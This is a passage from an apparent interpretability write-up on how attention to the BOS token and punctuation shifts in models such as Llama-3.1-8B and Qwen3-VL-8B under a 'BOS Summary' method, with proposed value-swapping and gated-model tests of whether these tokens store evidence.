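Later layers also attended less to BOS, whose share of attention fell by between 2 percentage points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 52 (Qwen3-VL-8B). In the Gemma models, most of that attention went to the image instead, while in Qwen3-VL-8B most of it went to the question and instructions.

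The task scores don't follow the size of this shift. Llama's average score on text tasks was 3.6 points above the best competing method's, while Qwen3-VL's average accuracy on image tasks was only 1.4 points above. On QuAC, a set of conversational questions, Llama scored lower with BOS Summary (48.7) than with an ordinary prompt (51.6).

The attention maps now look better because more weight falls on the content of the prompt. But BOS may also hold evidence, so dropping it from the map is no longer safe. Suppose BOS places 0.3 of its attention on "superb" in the chosen layer, and the final position later places 0.6 of its attention on BOS. The route from "superb" through BOS to the final position then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which a map without BOS would omit.

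The change also affects other tokens. In later layers, the header tokens before the review can attend to BOS and pick up information about the noodles, and a comma can pick up information from the clause after it. After the chosen layer, the causal mask therefore no longer prevents any position from being a storage token.

Matching activations to prompts shows that BOS contains information, but not that the model uses it. The higher scores could come from that information, from the extra attention to the prompt, or from both, and *BOS Summary* does not separate these effects. Replacing the values at BOS with those from another prompt could do so, and if the answer changes, BOS has become a storage token.

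### Testing explanations before and after the change

None of these changes prevents punctuation from storing evidence. A gate can remove an attention head's need to use a full stop as a sink, but the full stop can still collect a sentence's content for later layers to use. If sinks disappear, heavy attention to a full stop may become a better sign that it holds useful information, but this needs testing.

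A direct test would compare two models that differ only in this change, such as a gated and an ungated model trained on the same data. We would run the same attribution method and planted-evidence checks on both. For the gated model, we should score attention with and without multiplying by the gate. We should also swap the value vectors at commas and full stops in both models to see whether the change has moved evidence away from these tokens or only made the attribution map cleaner.
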